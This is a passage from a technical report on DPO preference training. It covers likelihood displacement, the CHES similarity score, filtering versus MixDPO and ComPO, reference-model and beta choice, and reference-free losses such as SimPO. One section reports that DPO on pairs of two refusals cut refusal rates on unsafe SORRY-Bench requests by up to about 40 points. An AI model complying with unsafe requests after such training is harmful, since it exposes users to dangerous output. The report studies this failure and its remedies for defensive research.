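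Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the chosen token's probability back up. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token gains less probability, or loses more, when its unembedding is more similar to the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. If $h$ cannot change, the chosen token never loses probability, as in the earlier calculation with free logits. They therefore conclude that the squeezing effect cannot be the full explanation.

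### The CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position, and these also affect the result. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two responses are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. If $H_c = (2, 0)$, the score is $6 - 4 = 2$ for $H_r = (3, 1)$ and $0 - 4 = -4$ for $H_r = (0, 1)$.

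CHES needs only one forward pass over the data, with no gradients, but it simplifies the theory considerably. The exact expression multiplies each inner product of two embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. CHES sets every coefficient to 1, because about 69% of them were positive on average in the models and datasets examined. It also scores each pair in isolation, although other pairs in a dataset can lower a chosen response's probability, for instance when the same answer is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another.

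To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another general preference dataset. They took groups of 512 pairs at five points of the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the groups' order by score exactly matched their order by how much probability the chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses gained probability. Results on AlpacaFarm and with the IPO loss were similar.

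Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Pal and colleagues, whose DPOP loss is covered in the section on protecting the chosen response, had shown in controlled settings in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. But when Razin and colleagues repeated their own test with pairs ranked by edit distance, the ranking did not predict displacement. The chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few falls were minor. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings also did not predict displacement.

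The two results are compatible. Nearly identical texts can cause displacement, as the "Positive sentiment" example showed, but wording is a poor guide to similarity in an ordinary dataset. For example, "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this request is dangerous" share no words, yet both are refusals.

CHES has a weakness of its own, which is length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. If every embedding were the same vector of length 1, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 5,000, and the reverse would score −7,500. Dropping high-scoring pairs would then leave mostly pairs with a longer chosen response, which would strengthen DPO's existing bias towards length. The remedy is to use averages, $\bar h_c$ and $\bar h_r$, in place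 of sums:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \bar h_c \cdot \bar h_r - \lVert \bar h_c\rVert^2$$

Both pairs in the example then score zero. The ranking test used the original score, so some of its success may come from length.

### Safety training that made models refuse less

The same researchers tried to make two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% for training. Each model generated two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose the preferred answer when both were of the same type. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals.

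After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability to the opposite kind of answer.

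When Razin and colleagues trained on only the pairs with two refusals, or only the pairs with two compliant answers, refusal rates fell as they had with the full dataset. They used the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, 50 times the rate in the one-word experiments, so a lower learning rate might have done less harm.

They compared three remedies:

- **Filtering** kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores.
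- **An SFT term** added supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses to the DPO loss, with all pairs retained.
- **Human-labelled pairs** replaced the models' own answers with one refusal and one compliant answer from a varied set of other models.

All three prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the researchers had tuned its weight to maximize the refusal rate. One likely reason is that the SFT term acts on every chosen response, including the compliant ones from pairs that contained no refusal. With the human-labelled pairs, the chosen responses gained probability and no displacement occurred.

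Filtering kept 5% of about 370 pairs, or 18, which is less than one batch of 32. The full dataset gave the models about twelve updates. Filtering may therefore have avoided the harm partly because the models trained less, although that cannot explain why refusals increased. A run on 18 randomly selected pairs would help separate the effect of less training from the effect of which pairs were chosen. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again above that.

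Pairs with two answers of the same type also tended to have the highest CHES scores. In a task with such clear categories, a developer could find many of the harmful pairs from the judge's labels alone, so CHES is more useful when no such labels exist.

### The case for keeping difficult pairs

Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is always harmful, and they leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B and found that filtering made the model worse. The paper proposes an alternative, MixDPO, which keeps every pair but trains on the difficult ones with a different loss.

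MixDPO measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between the ratings that a language model gave its two responses when the dataset was built. A pair is difficult if this difference is below a threshold. The default threshold of 0.5 makes 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs difficult. Training starts with DPO on the other pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the difficult pairs. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

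| Training | Length-corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| DPO, 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The losses from CHES filtering fit the distinction between benign and catastrophic displacement. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so displaced probability can go to another good one, while filtering removes useful comparisons. Scoring 60,000 pairs for filtering also took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

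Three runs that shared a DPO stage and differed only in how they treated the difficult pairs provide the most direct evidence for switching the loss. Supervised fine-tuning on those pairs gave a clearly better length-corrected win rate than discarding them or continuing with DPO. MixDPO also beat DPO when Pang and colleagues started from Mistral 7B (7.7% against 5.1%) and from Llama 3 8B Instruct (29.5% against 19.5%).

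But the gain is fragile, and MixDPO fell below plain DPO at higher thresholds. It also fell below plain DPO, to 8.7%, when the researchers simulated rating errors by swapping the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next most difficult tenth. With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, while DPO scored 20.4%. Longer answers probably account for much of the apparent improvement, since the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate rose far above the corrected one.

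A pair with a small rating difference does not necessarily have a high CHES score, because two answers can earn equal ratings for different reasons, such as one for accuracy and the other for clarity. In UltraFeedback, pairs with smaller rating differences tended to have embeddings that were further apart, as measured by a separate embedding model. So although MixDPO's results show that a pair that is hard to rank can still contain a response worth imitating, they do not show that the pairs responsible for displacement are safe to keep.

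### Learning from similar pairs without a gradient

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use difficult pairs in another way. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely. It therefore needs no differentiable loss for these pairs.

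First, DPO trains on the clear pairs. A pair counts as similar if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3, and ComPO then works through a sample of these. At each step, it tries 1,600 to 1,800 random changes $z_i$ to the output layer, which holds the unembeddings. A change succeeds, with $q_i = 1$, only if the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Otherwise $q_i = -1$. With $p$ for the share of successes and $\gamma$ for the step size, the output layer's parameters $\theta$ move by

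$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\, p\, \frac{\sum_i q_i z_i}{\lVert \sum_i q_i z_i \rVert}$$

DPO accepts any update that widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, even if both become less likely, whereas ComPO counts such a change as a failure. The practical version of ComPO drops the smallest entries of the update, so that it affects only about 1% of the output layer, and skips the step if 20% or fewer of the changes succeed. In a check on one pair, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520.

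The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, clear pairs | DPO on clear pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Dropping the similar pairs barely changed DPO's result, but using 100 of them in ComPO raised the win rate by 1 to 3 points. The typical gain may be smaller, because the 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct equals the best of five runs. The mean of those runs was 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average advantage over DPO was only about one point. On Arena-Hard, the same model's score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that ComPO's shorter answers put it at a disadvantage there, because the benchmark does not correct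 for length, but they say this does not establish the cause.

With 3,300 random changes per step, ComPO helped almost equally after DPO on all pairs (27.0%) and after DPO on only the clear pairs (27.1%), so the benefit seems to come from the extra stage, not from keeping similar pairs out of DPO. That stage is slow. At the reported speed of 50 seconds for 600 changes on 30 A40 GPUs, 100 steps with 1,600 changes each would take almost four hours. A later version also samples new answers from the policy to control the step size.

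### The quality of the chosen response

All these methods rank pairs by how far apart the two responses are. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters more than this gap. They collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model and varied one member of the pair at a time. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two sets of prompts.

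| Chosen and rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low and worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium and worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High and worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best and worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best and high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

When the rejected response was always the worst one, results improved steadily as the chosen response got better. Varying the quality of the rejected response made little difference if the chosen response was always the best one. Even pairing the best response with a rejected response from the "high" group, which was close to it in quality, gave better results than any pair with a weaker chosen response.

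A second experiment compared the effect of the chosen response's quality with that of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while holding the difference roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Increasing the difference by changing only the rejected responses raised it by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $q_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $q_r$, that policy satisfies

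$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{q_c(y \mid x)}{q_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, with rejected responses sampled from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the rejected-response distribution $q_r$ cancel. The best policy is then the chosen-response distribution $q_c$, so DPO learns to imitate the chosen responses. At small $\beta$, DPO also comes close to supervised fine-tuning if the chosen responses are fixed and the policy keeps generating the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%.

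They also prove that a response absent from the data keeps its probability during DPO training. This result is harder to reconcile with real models, since "Yes" gained probability in the one-word experiments without appearing in the pair.

The results of supervised fine-tuning are limited by the quality of the responses the model learns to imitate. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all of UltraFeedback's original chosen responses, without DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate was only 0.3%. Pan and colleagues selected the best of five responses from a wider pool, which may explain much of the difference in results, though the starting models and training settings also differed.

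The source of the rejected responses can also affect the win rate. When the policy generated 10% of them, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. The reward model that ranked all these responses may favor some of the same qualities as the benchmark's judge, so the experiments are less informative about qualities that neither detects.

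### A procedure for a new dataset

No cutoff has worked across tasks, so the treatment of similar pairs has to depend on what they contain.

1. **Check the chosen responses first.** Replace weak ones with better answers where possible, since this has brought larger gains than widening the difference between the two responses.
2. **Score the pairs.** Compute the length-normalized CHES score with the model about to undergo training, because the score depends on its embeddings. For a large dataset, start with a random sample of a few thousand pairs. Record rating differences separately if the dataset includes ratings.
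3. **Read the most similar pairs.** Look at about 100 with the highest scores and some with the lowest. Note whether the two responses reach the same verdict, whether the label is right, and what the model might say if both became less likely.
4. **Run a small test.** Train briefly on a few hundred high-scoring pairs and, separately, on the same number of low-scoring ones. Compare the chosen log-probabilities and read newly generated answers. If the high-scoring group shows no harmful shift, there is little reason to filter.
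5. **Choose a treatment.** Filter when displaced probability could go to dangerous or incorrect answers, as with pairs of two refusals. If the chosen response is good in itself, supervised fine-tuning on it is an alternative to discarding the pair. This would be a mistake for a pair of two compliant answers to an unsafe request, because it would teach the model to comply. For open-ended tasks, keep the pairs and try training on the clearest ones first.
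6. **Compare with a fair control.** Train on a random subset of the same size for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a benefit of shorter training can look like a benefit of filtering. Compare the two models' answers with the length-corrected judging described in the previous section.

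## Choosing the reference model and the strength β

Besides preference pairs, a DPO run needs a reference model and a value of $\beta$, usually the SFT model and 0.1. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* argues that researchers too rarely ask which model should serve as the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied both settings and found that neither default was the best.

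### How small β can be

They started from two SFT models with seven billion parameters, one based on Mistral 7B and one, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They trained each on UltraFeedback for three epochs, using its initial version as the reference. The table shows, in percent, length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by two measures on held-out pairs: reward accuracy, which uses the implicit reward, and ranking accuracy, which uses the policy's own probabilities.

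| $\beta$ | Mistral: win rate | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: win rate | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5 | 8.50 | – | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 9.38 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 9.96 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 10.46 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 7.86 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
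| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6 | 70.4 | degenerate | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Both models did best at a much smaller $\beta$ than 0.1, but halving the best value lowered the Mistral model's score by almost four points and left Tulu 2 worse than before training. The next larger value tested lowered the score by only 0.2 points for the Mistral model and 0.5 for Tulu 2, which is within the benchmark's noise, since scores in this range have a standard deviation of about 0.8. When two values give similar scores, the larger is therefore the safer choice. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001, although its scores between those two values hardly differed.

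The last row shows that at $\beta = 0.005$, the policies ranked far more pairs correctly than at any other setting, but their answers were worse or unusable.

A small $\beta$ corrects more rankings because a pair's weight in the gradient falls more slowly as the log-ratio difference grows. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. The log-ratio difference then has to reach 20 before the policy's ranking changes. At that point, the pair's weight has fallen to 24% of its starting value with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 90% with $\beta = 0.01$.

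The same persistence makes individual token probabilities extreme. Liu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the trained Mistral models with those of the reference model. Most tokens had become somewhat less likely, and a small share had changed enormously. This share was larger when $\beta$ was small. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, so answers became longer as $\beta$ fell. A developer who lowers $\beta$ can watch for this by logging the marker's probability, which may shift before the average log-ratio of whole responses looks unusual.

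Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation loss, but Barla and colleagues found that this rule can miss the best checkpoint. A different stopping rule might also change which $\beta$ is best.

### Rankings that training leaves wrong

Chen and colleagues, who derived the loss a pair must reach before its order is correct, also measured how often pairs reach it. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dialogue dataset. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

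Published models show the same pattern. On one validation set, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, both trained with DPO, ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. With perfect training on the raters' true preferences and a typical $\beta$, both would have ranked about 99% correctly. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the measured accuracy to 54% for Zephyr and 53% for Tulu 2, so response length explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

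Would it help to weaken the reference? To find out, Chen and colleagues multiplied its contribution to the loss by a factor $\kappa$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The factor $\kappa$ scales the reference model's preference, with $\kappa = 1$ in standard DPO and $\kappa = 0$ removing the reference. A smaller $\kappa$ makes a wrong ranking easier to correct because it shrinks that preference. The researchers trained Pythia models at nine values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a model's parameters stayed near their starting point, but further away, ranking accuracy kept rising and win rate fell. The same happened within a single ordinary DPO run while the test loss was still improving.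 Once win rates have stopped rising, correcting more rankings is therefore a poor reason to weaken the reference further.

### A stronger model as the reference

A better reference model seems preferable, since the policy has to stay near it. Liu and colleagues tried Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference models, which on their own score 20.55% and 34.40% on AlpacaEval. The table gives the best win rate for each combination and the $\beta$ that produced it.

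| Policy | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the policy. Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2, and with the Mistral reference it fell below its untrained score and degenerated at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. The Llama 3 reference helped Tulu 2 even though the two models use different tokenizers. Two policies and two references are too few to establish what makes a pair of models compatible. One likely problem is the mismatched start described earlier, in which the implicit rewards are already large before training.

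The best $\beta$ was about 50 to 100 times larger with a suitable strong reference, and the formula for the ideal policy explains why. Its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ approaches one as $\beta$ grows, so a large $\beta$ pulls the policy towards the reference. This would cancel the training if the reference were the policy's starting point, but it helps when the reference is better than that starting point. At $\beta = 10$, where the preference labels should have little influence on the ideal policy, the Mistral model still reached 18.74%.

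Much of the gain thus looks like imitation of the reference. The trained model also scored slightly lower than the reference, which was the same size, so a developer who had the reference could have used it instead. A stronger reference makes more sense when it is too large or expensive to deploy.

### Updating the reference during training

Developers can also let the reference follow the policy. The standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits each update relative to the previous version of the policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues brought the moving reference to DPO with the two updates mentioned in the first section. They call the copy, made every $\tau$ steps, a hard update and the gradual blend a soft update:

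$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

A hard update resets the reward gap to zero. Suppose that at $\beta = 0.1$ the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen from −120 to −130 and that of the rejected one from −110 to −150. The reward gap is 3, and the pair's weight has dropped to about a tenth of its initial value. After the policy is copied into the reference, the gap is zero and the weight returns to its initial value. If the next stage repeats the same changes, the log-probabilities end at −140 and −190. The logged reward of the chosen response is −1 at the end of both stages, although its total change since SFT corresponds to a reward of −2. Developers who update the reference should therefore keep the original SFT log-probabilities for monitoring.

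The constraint loosens because nothing ties the policy to the SFT model any longer. If every stage reached its exact optimum for the same reward $r$, the policy after $k$ stages would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the solution of a single stage with $\beta/k$. The update can also restart a harmful drift. Pairs that had almost stopped contributing push again at full strength, and a chosen response that has lost probability gets its lower level as the new zero.

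Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the restart can help. The loss surface flattens as the gap grows, and they suspect this makes it hard for a run to recover once chosen responses have started losing probability. Resetting the gap restores the curvature. In the toy language of 27 sequences described earlier, both kinds of update lowered the probability of sequences outside the pair and raised that of the chosen sequence, averaged over 100 runs.

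Results on Llama 3 8B were strong. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | Soft update, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Hard update, every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, AlpacaEval | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| SFT model, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Instruct model, AlpacaEval | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct model, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

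Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), whose setup they copied, so differences between the two groups' runs may account for part of the gain. The strength of the update also mattered. A soft update with $\alpha = 0.1$, starting from the SFT model, scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval, slightly below DPO.

Lowering $\beta$ alone did not reproduce the benefit of updating the reference. On dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, the researchers compared DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ with updated references at $\beta = 0.03$. Both settings moved the policy equally far from the SFT model by KL divergence, but GPT-4 rated the answers from the models with updated references higher. Those models also kept more probability on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which suggests that less probability had shifted to unseen responses.

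The update schedule doesn't transfer between tasks. One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 478 steps, so copying the policy into the reference every 32 steps resets the reference 14 times. On the dialogue data, copying every 64 steps resets it 19 times, and the resulting model lost to plain DPO in 51% of comparisons and won 30%. With a single copy late in the run, the model won 43% and lost 35%. Several of the larger Pythia models did no better than DPO with the standard settings. Training also became unstable at $\alpha = 0.9$ and when the policy was copied more often than every 16 steps.

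A plausible cause of that instability is that the soft reference follows the policy too closely. If the parameters moved at a steady rate, a reference with $\alpha = 0.8$ would trail the policy by only a quarter of a step. Every gap would then stay near zero, and every pair would keep almost its full weight, however well the policy had learned it. This is risky because in the original DPO experiments, a model trained without the weighting ended up repeating one word.

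### Starting again with a trained reference

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, make the weighting their main concern. They treat the reference as a device for deciding how much each pair counts, which follows from writing out the pair's weight:

$$\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

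When the policy and reference model start out identical, every pair has an initial weight of 0.5. Pre-DPO instead runs DPO or SimPO once, uses the resulting model as the reference, and trains the original SFT model again on the same pairs. Suppose the SFT model assigns equal probability to both responses in each of two pairs, and the first run raises the chosen response's log-probability advantage to 20 in one pair but lowers it to −5 in the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the second run starts with weights of 0.88 and 0.38. It gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned easily and less to those that conflicted with the rest, some of which may be mislabelled.

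The second run gained an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 2.6 on Arena-Hard across Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B models, at roughly twice the training compute. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gain in a similar experiment. When they retrained their Mistral model with its best DPO version as the reference, the win rate rose from 16.24% to 16.75% at the best of five $\beta$ values and fell at the other four.

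Pre-DPO could also carry faults from its first run into its second. If the first run learned to prefer long answers, pairs with a longer chosen response would start the second run with the highest weights. Neither set of experiments tested for this. A reward gap of zero also now means that the policy separates the two responses as strongly as the first model did.

### Removing the reference

The simplest way to stop a small reference probability from inflating the reward is to remove the denominator. Liu and colleagues tested this by using $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the reward and changing nothing else. The loss then corresponds to an RLHF problem with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, and the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ alone. That policy would give a garbled response and a fluent one the same probability if their rewards were equal. In practice, the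 policy stays fluent only if it starts fluent and training doesn't move it too far.

The Mistral model trained this way reached 12.84% on AlpacaEval, against 16.25% for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. Using the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as the denominator gave a score of 13.63% and answers of 389 tokens, so even a crude denominator kept length under control. A long response has a low probability under both models, so most of the effect of length cancels in the ratio.

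Meng and colleagues address length directly. SimPO, their reference-free loss, uses the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The recommended ranges for SimPO are 2 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$. $\beta$ looks large only because SimPO divides the log-probability by the response's length. On a 250-token response, a $\beta$ of 2.5 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, the coefficient that worked best for DPO in the Mistral runs above. If the chosen response averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0, their rewards at $\beta = 2.5$ are −2.0 and −2.5. The gap is 0.5, so with $\gamma = 1$ the loss is 0.97. The averages have to differ by 0.4 for the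 reward gap to reach $\gamma$. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no fixed starting loss, so the check for 0.693 at the first step does not apply.

The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the two parts of the method removed in turn for the Mistral models.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO without length normalization | SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 16.8 |
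| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | – | – |

Without length normalization, SimPO was worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. This agrees with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and both results indicate that removing the reference does not explain why SimPO works. Choosing $\beta$ well also matters. ORPO, a reference-free loss that adds a comparison of the two responses' odds to supervised fine-tuning, scored 14.7%. This was higher than the published Zephyr model, which was trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but lower than the 16.25% that DPO reached at $\beta = 0.01$.

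### What removing the denominator cures

SimPO's reward ranks responses in the same order as the policy's average log-probability per token. Under DPO, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the reward ranked correctly. With SimPO, a response also can't earn a large reward merely because the reference model assigned it a low probability. SimPO training took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO implementation, though storing the reference log-probabilities in advance gives DPO much of the same saving.

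But SimPO's loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities. Averages of −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one give the same loss as −1.8 and −2.2, yet a 100-token chosen response is about $10^{43}$ times less likely in the second case. SimPO would also give the same loss to the two equal-loss policies in the three-response example if the responses had the same length. The lost probability can move to any other response, and the loss has no reference model to measure how far the policy has moved.

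Meng and colleagues saw a version of this when they raised $\gamma$. Reward accuracy kept improving, while the chosen responses lost likelihood and the win rate rose and then fell. This is over-optimization in the sense used throughout this report, caused by raising $\gamma$ instead of by training longer. In their main runs they measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. They also warn that, without explicit regularization, a degenerate model could in principle reach a low SimPO loss. N-SimPO, which the next section covers, adds a term to protect the chosen response's likelihood.

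### Adapting the margin

A single $\gamma$ for all pairs is hard to set. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 with Pythia 2.8B raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on pairs with similar rewards, but barely changed it on pairs with very different ones. Two methods replace the fixed target.

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, and $\gamma$ as that model's preference for the chosen response. The interpretation of $\gamma$ is doubtful, because a uniform model has no preference and its contribution cancels exactly after length normalization, but the method doesn't depend on it. AlphaDPO replaces $\gamma$ with $\gamma + \alpha M^*$, where $M^*$ is the pair's DPO reward gap, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the dataset. This target is held constant when computing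 the gradient. Pairs that have already moved furthest from the reference get the highest targets, which partly reverses DPO's tendency to make smaller updates on pairs it has already learned. Increasing $\alpha$ left the likelihood of chosen responses almost unchanged, unlike increasing $\gamma$. The win rate still declined modestly as KL divergence grew.

ξ-DPO drops the reference again and makes the margin relative. With $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ for the average log-probabilities per token, it minimizes

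$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi-\frac{\ell_c-\ell_r}{|\ell_c+\ell_r|}\right)^2\right]$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair nearly stops contributing once its ratio exceeds $\xi$. Without this function, the loss pulled well-separated pairs back together, and the win rate on Llama 3 dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%. Developers set $\xi$ to the 95th percentile of the untrained model's ratios on the dataset if a strong reward model ranked the responses, and to the 99.9th if a weaker one did.

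In Fan and colleagues' training curves, the chosen and rejected rewards both fell under AlphaDPO, while under ξ-DPO the chosen reward rose and the rejected reward fell. The ξ-DPO formula encourages this outcome but does not guarantee it. If both average rewards fall by the same amount, the ratio shrinks and the loss increases, but the gradient treats the denominator as a constant, so it does not counteract the shared fall.

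The table compares the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, again with length-corrected win rates. The third column shows results when a stronger reward model ranks the training responses.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct, stronger ranking | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.3 | 40.2 | 51.9 | 70.4 |
| SimPO | 30.2 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 72.4 |
| AlphaDPO | 32.3 | 46.6 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
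| ξ-DPO | 33.2 | 47.1 | 57.5 | 75.4 |

AlphaDPO and ξ-DPO beat SimPO in every column, usually by two or three points. Differences of that size call for caution, because DPO's own score varies more than that between papers. On Mistral 7B Instruct with the same dataset, Wu and colleagues report 20.3% for DPO and Meng and colleagues report 26.8%, although both groups tuned its settings. The stronger ranking of the training responses also raised DPO's score on Llama 3 by almost 12 points, more than any change of loss did in that column.

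## Adding a term that protects the chosen response

DPO can widen the reward gap while both responses in a pair lose probability, and changing the reference model or margin does not prevent this. The remedies in this section keep the preference pairs and most of the loss, but either penalize the drop in probability or weaken the gradient that causes it.

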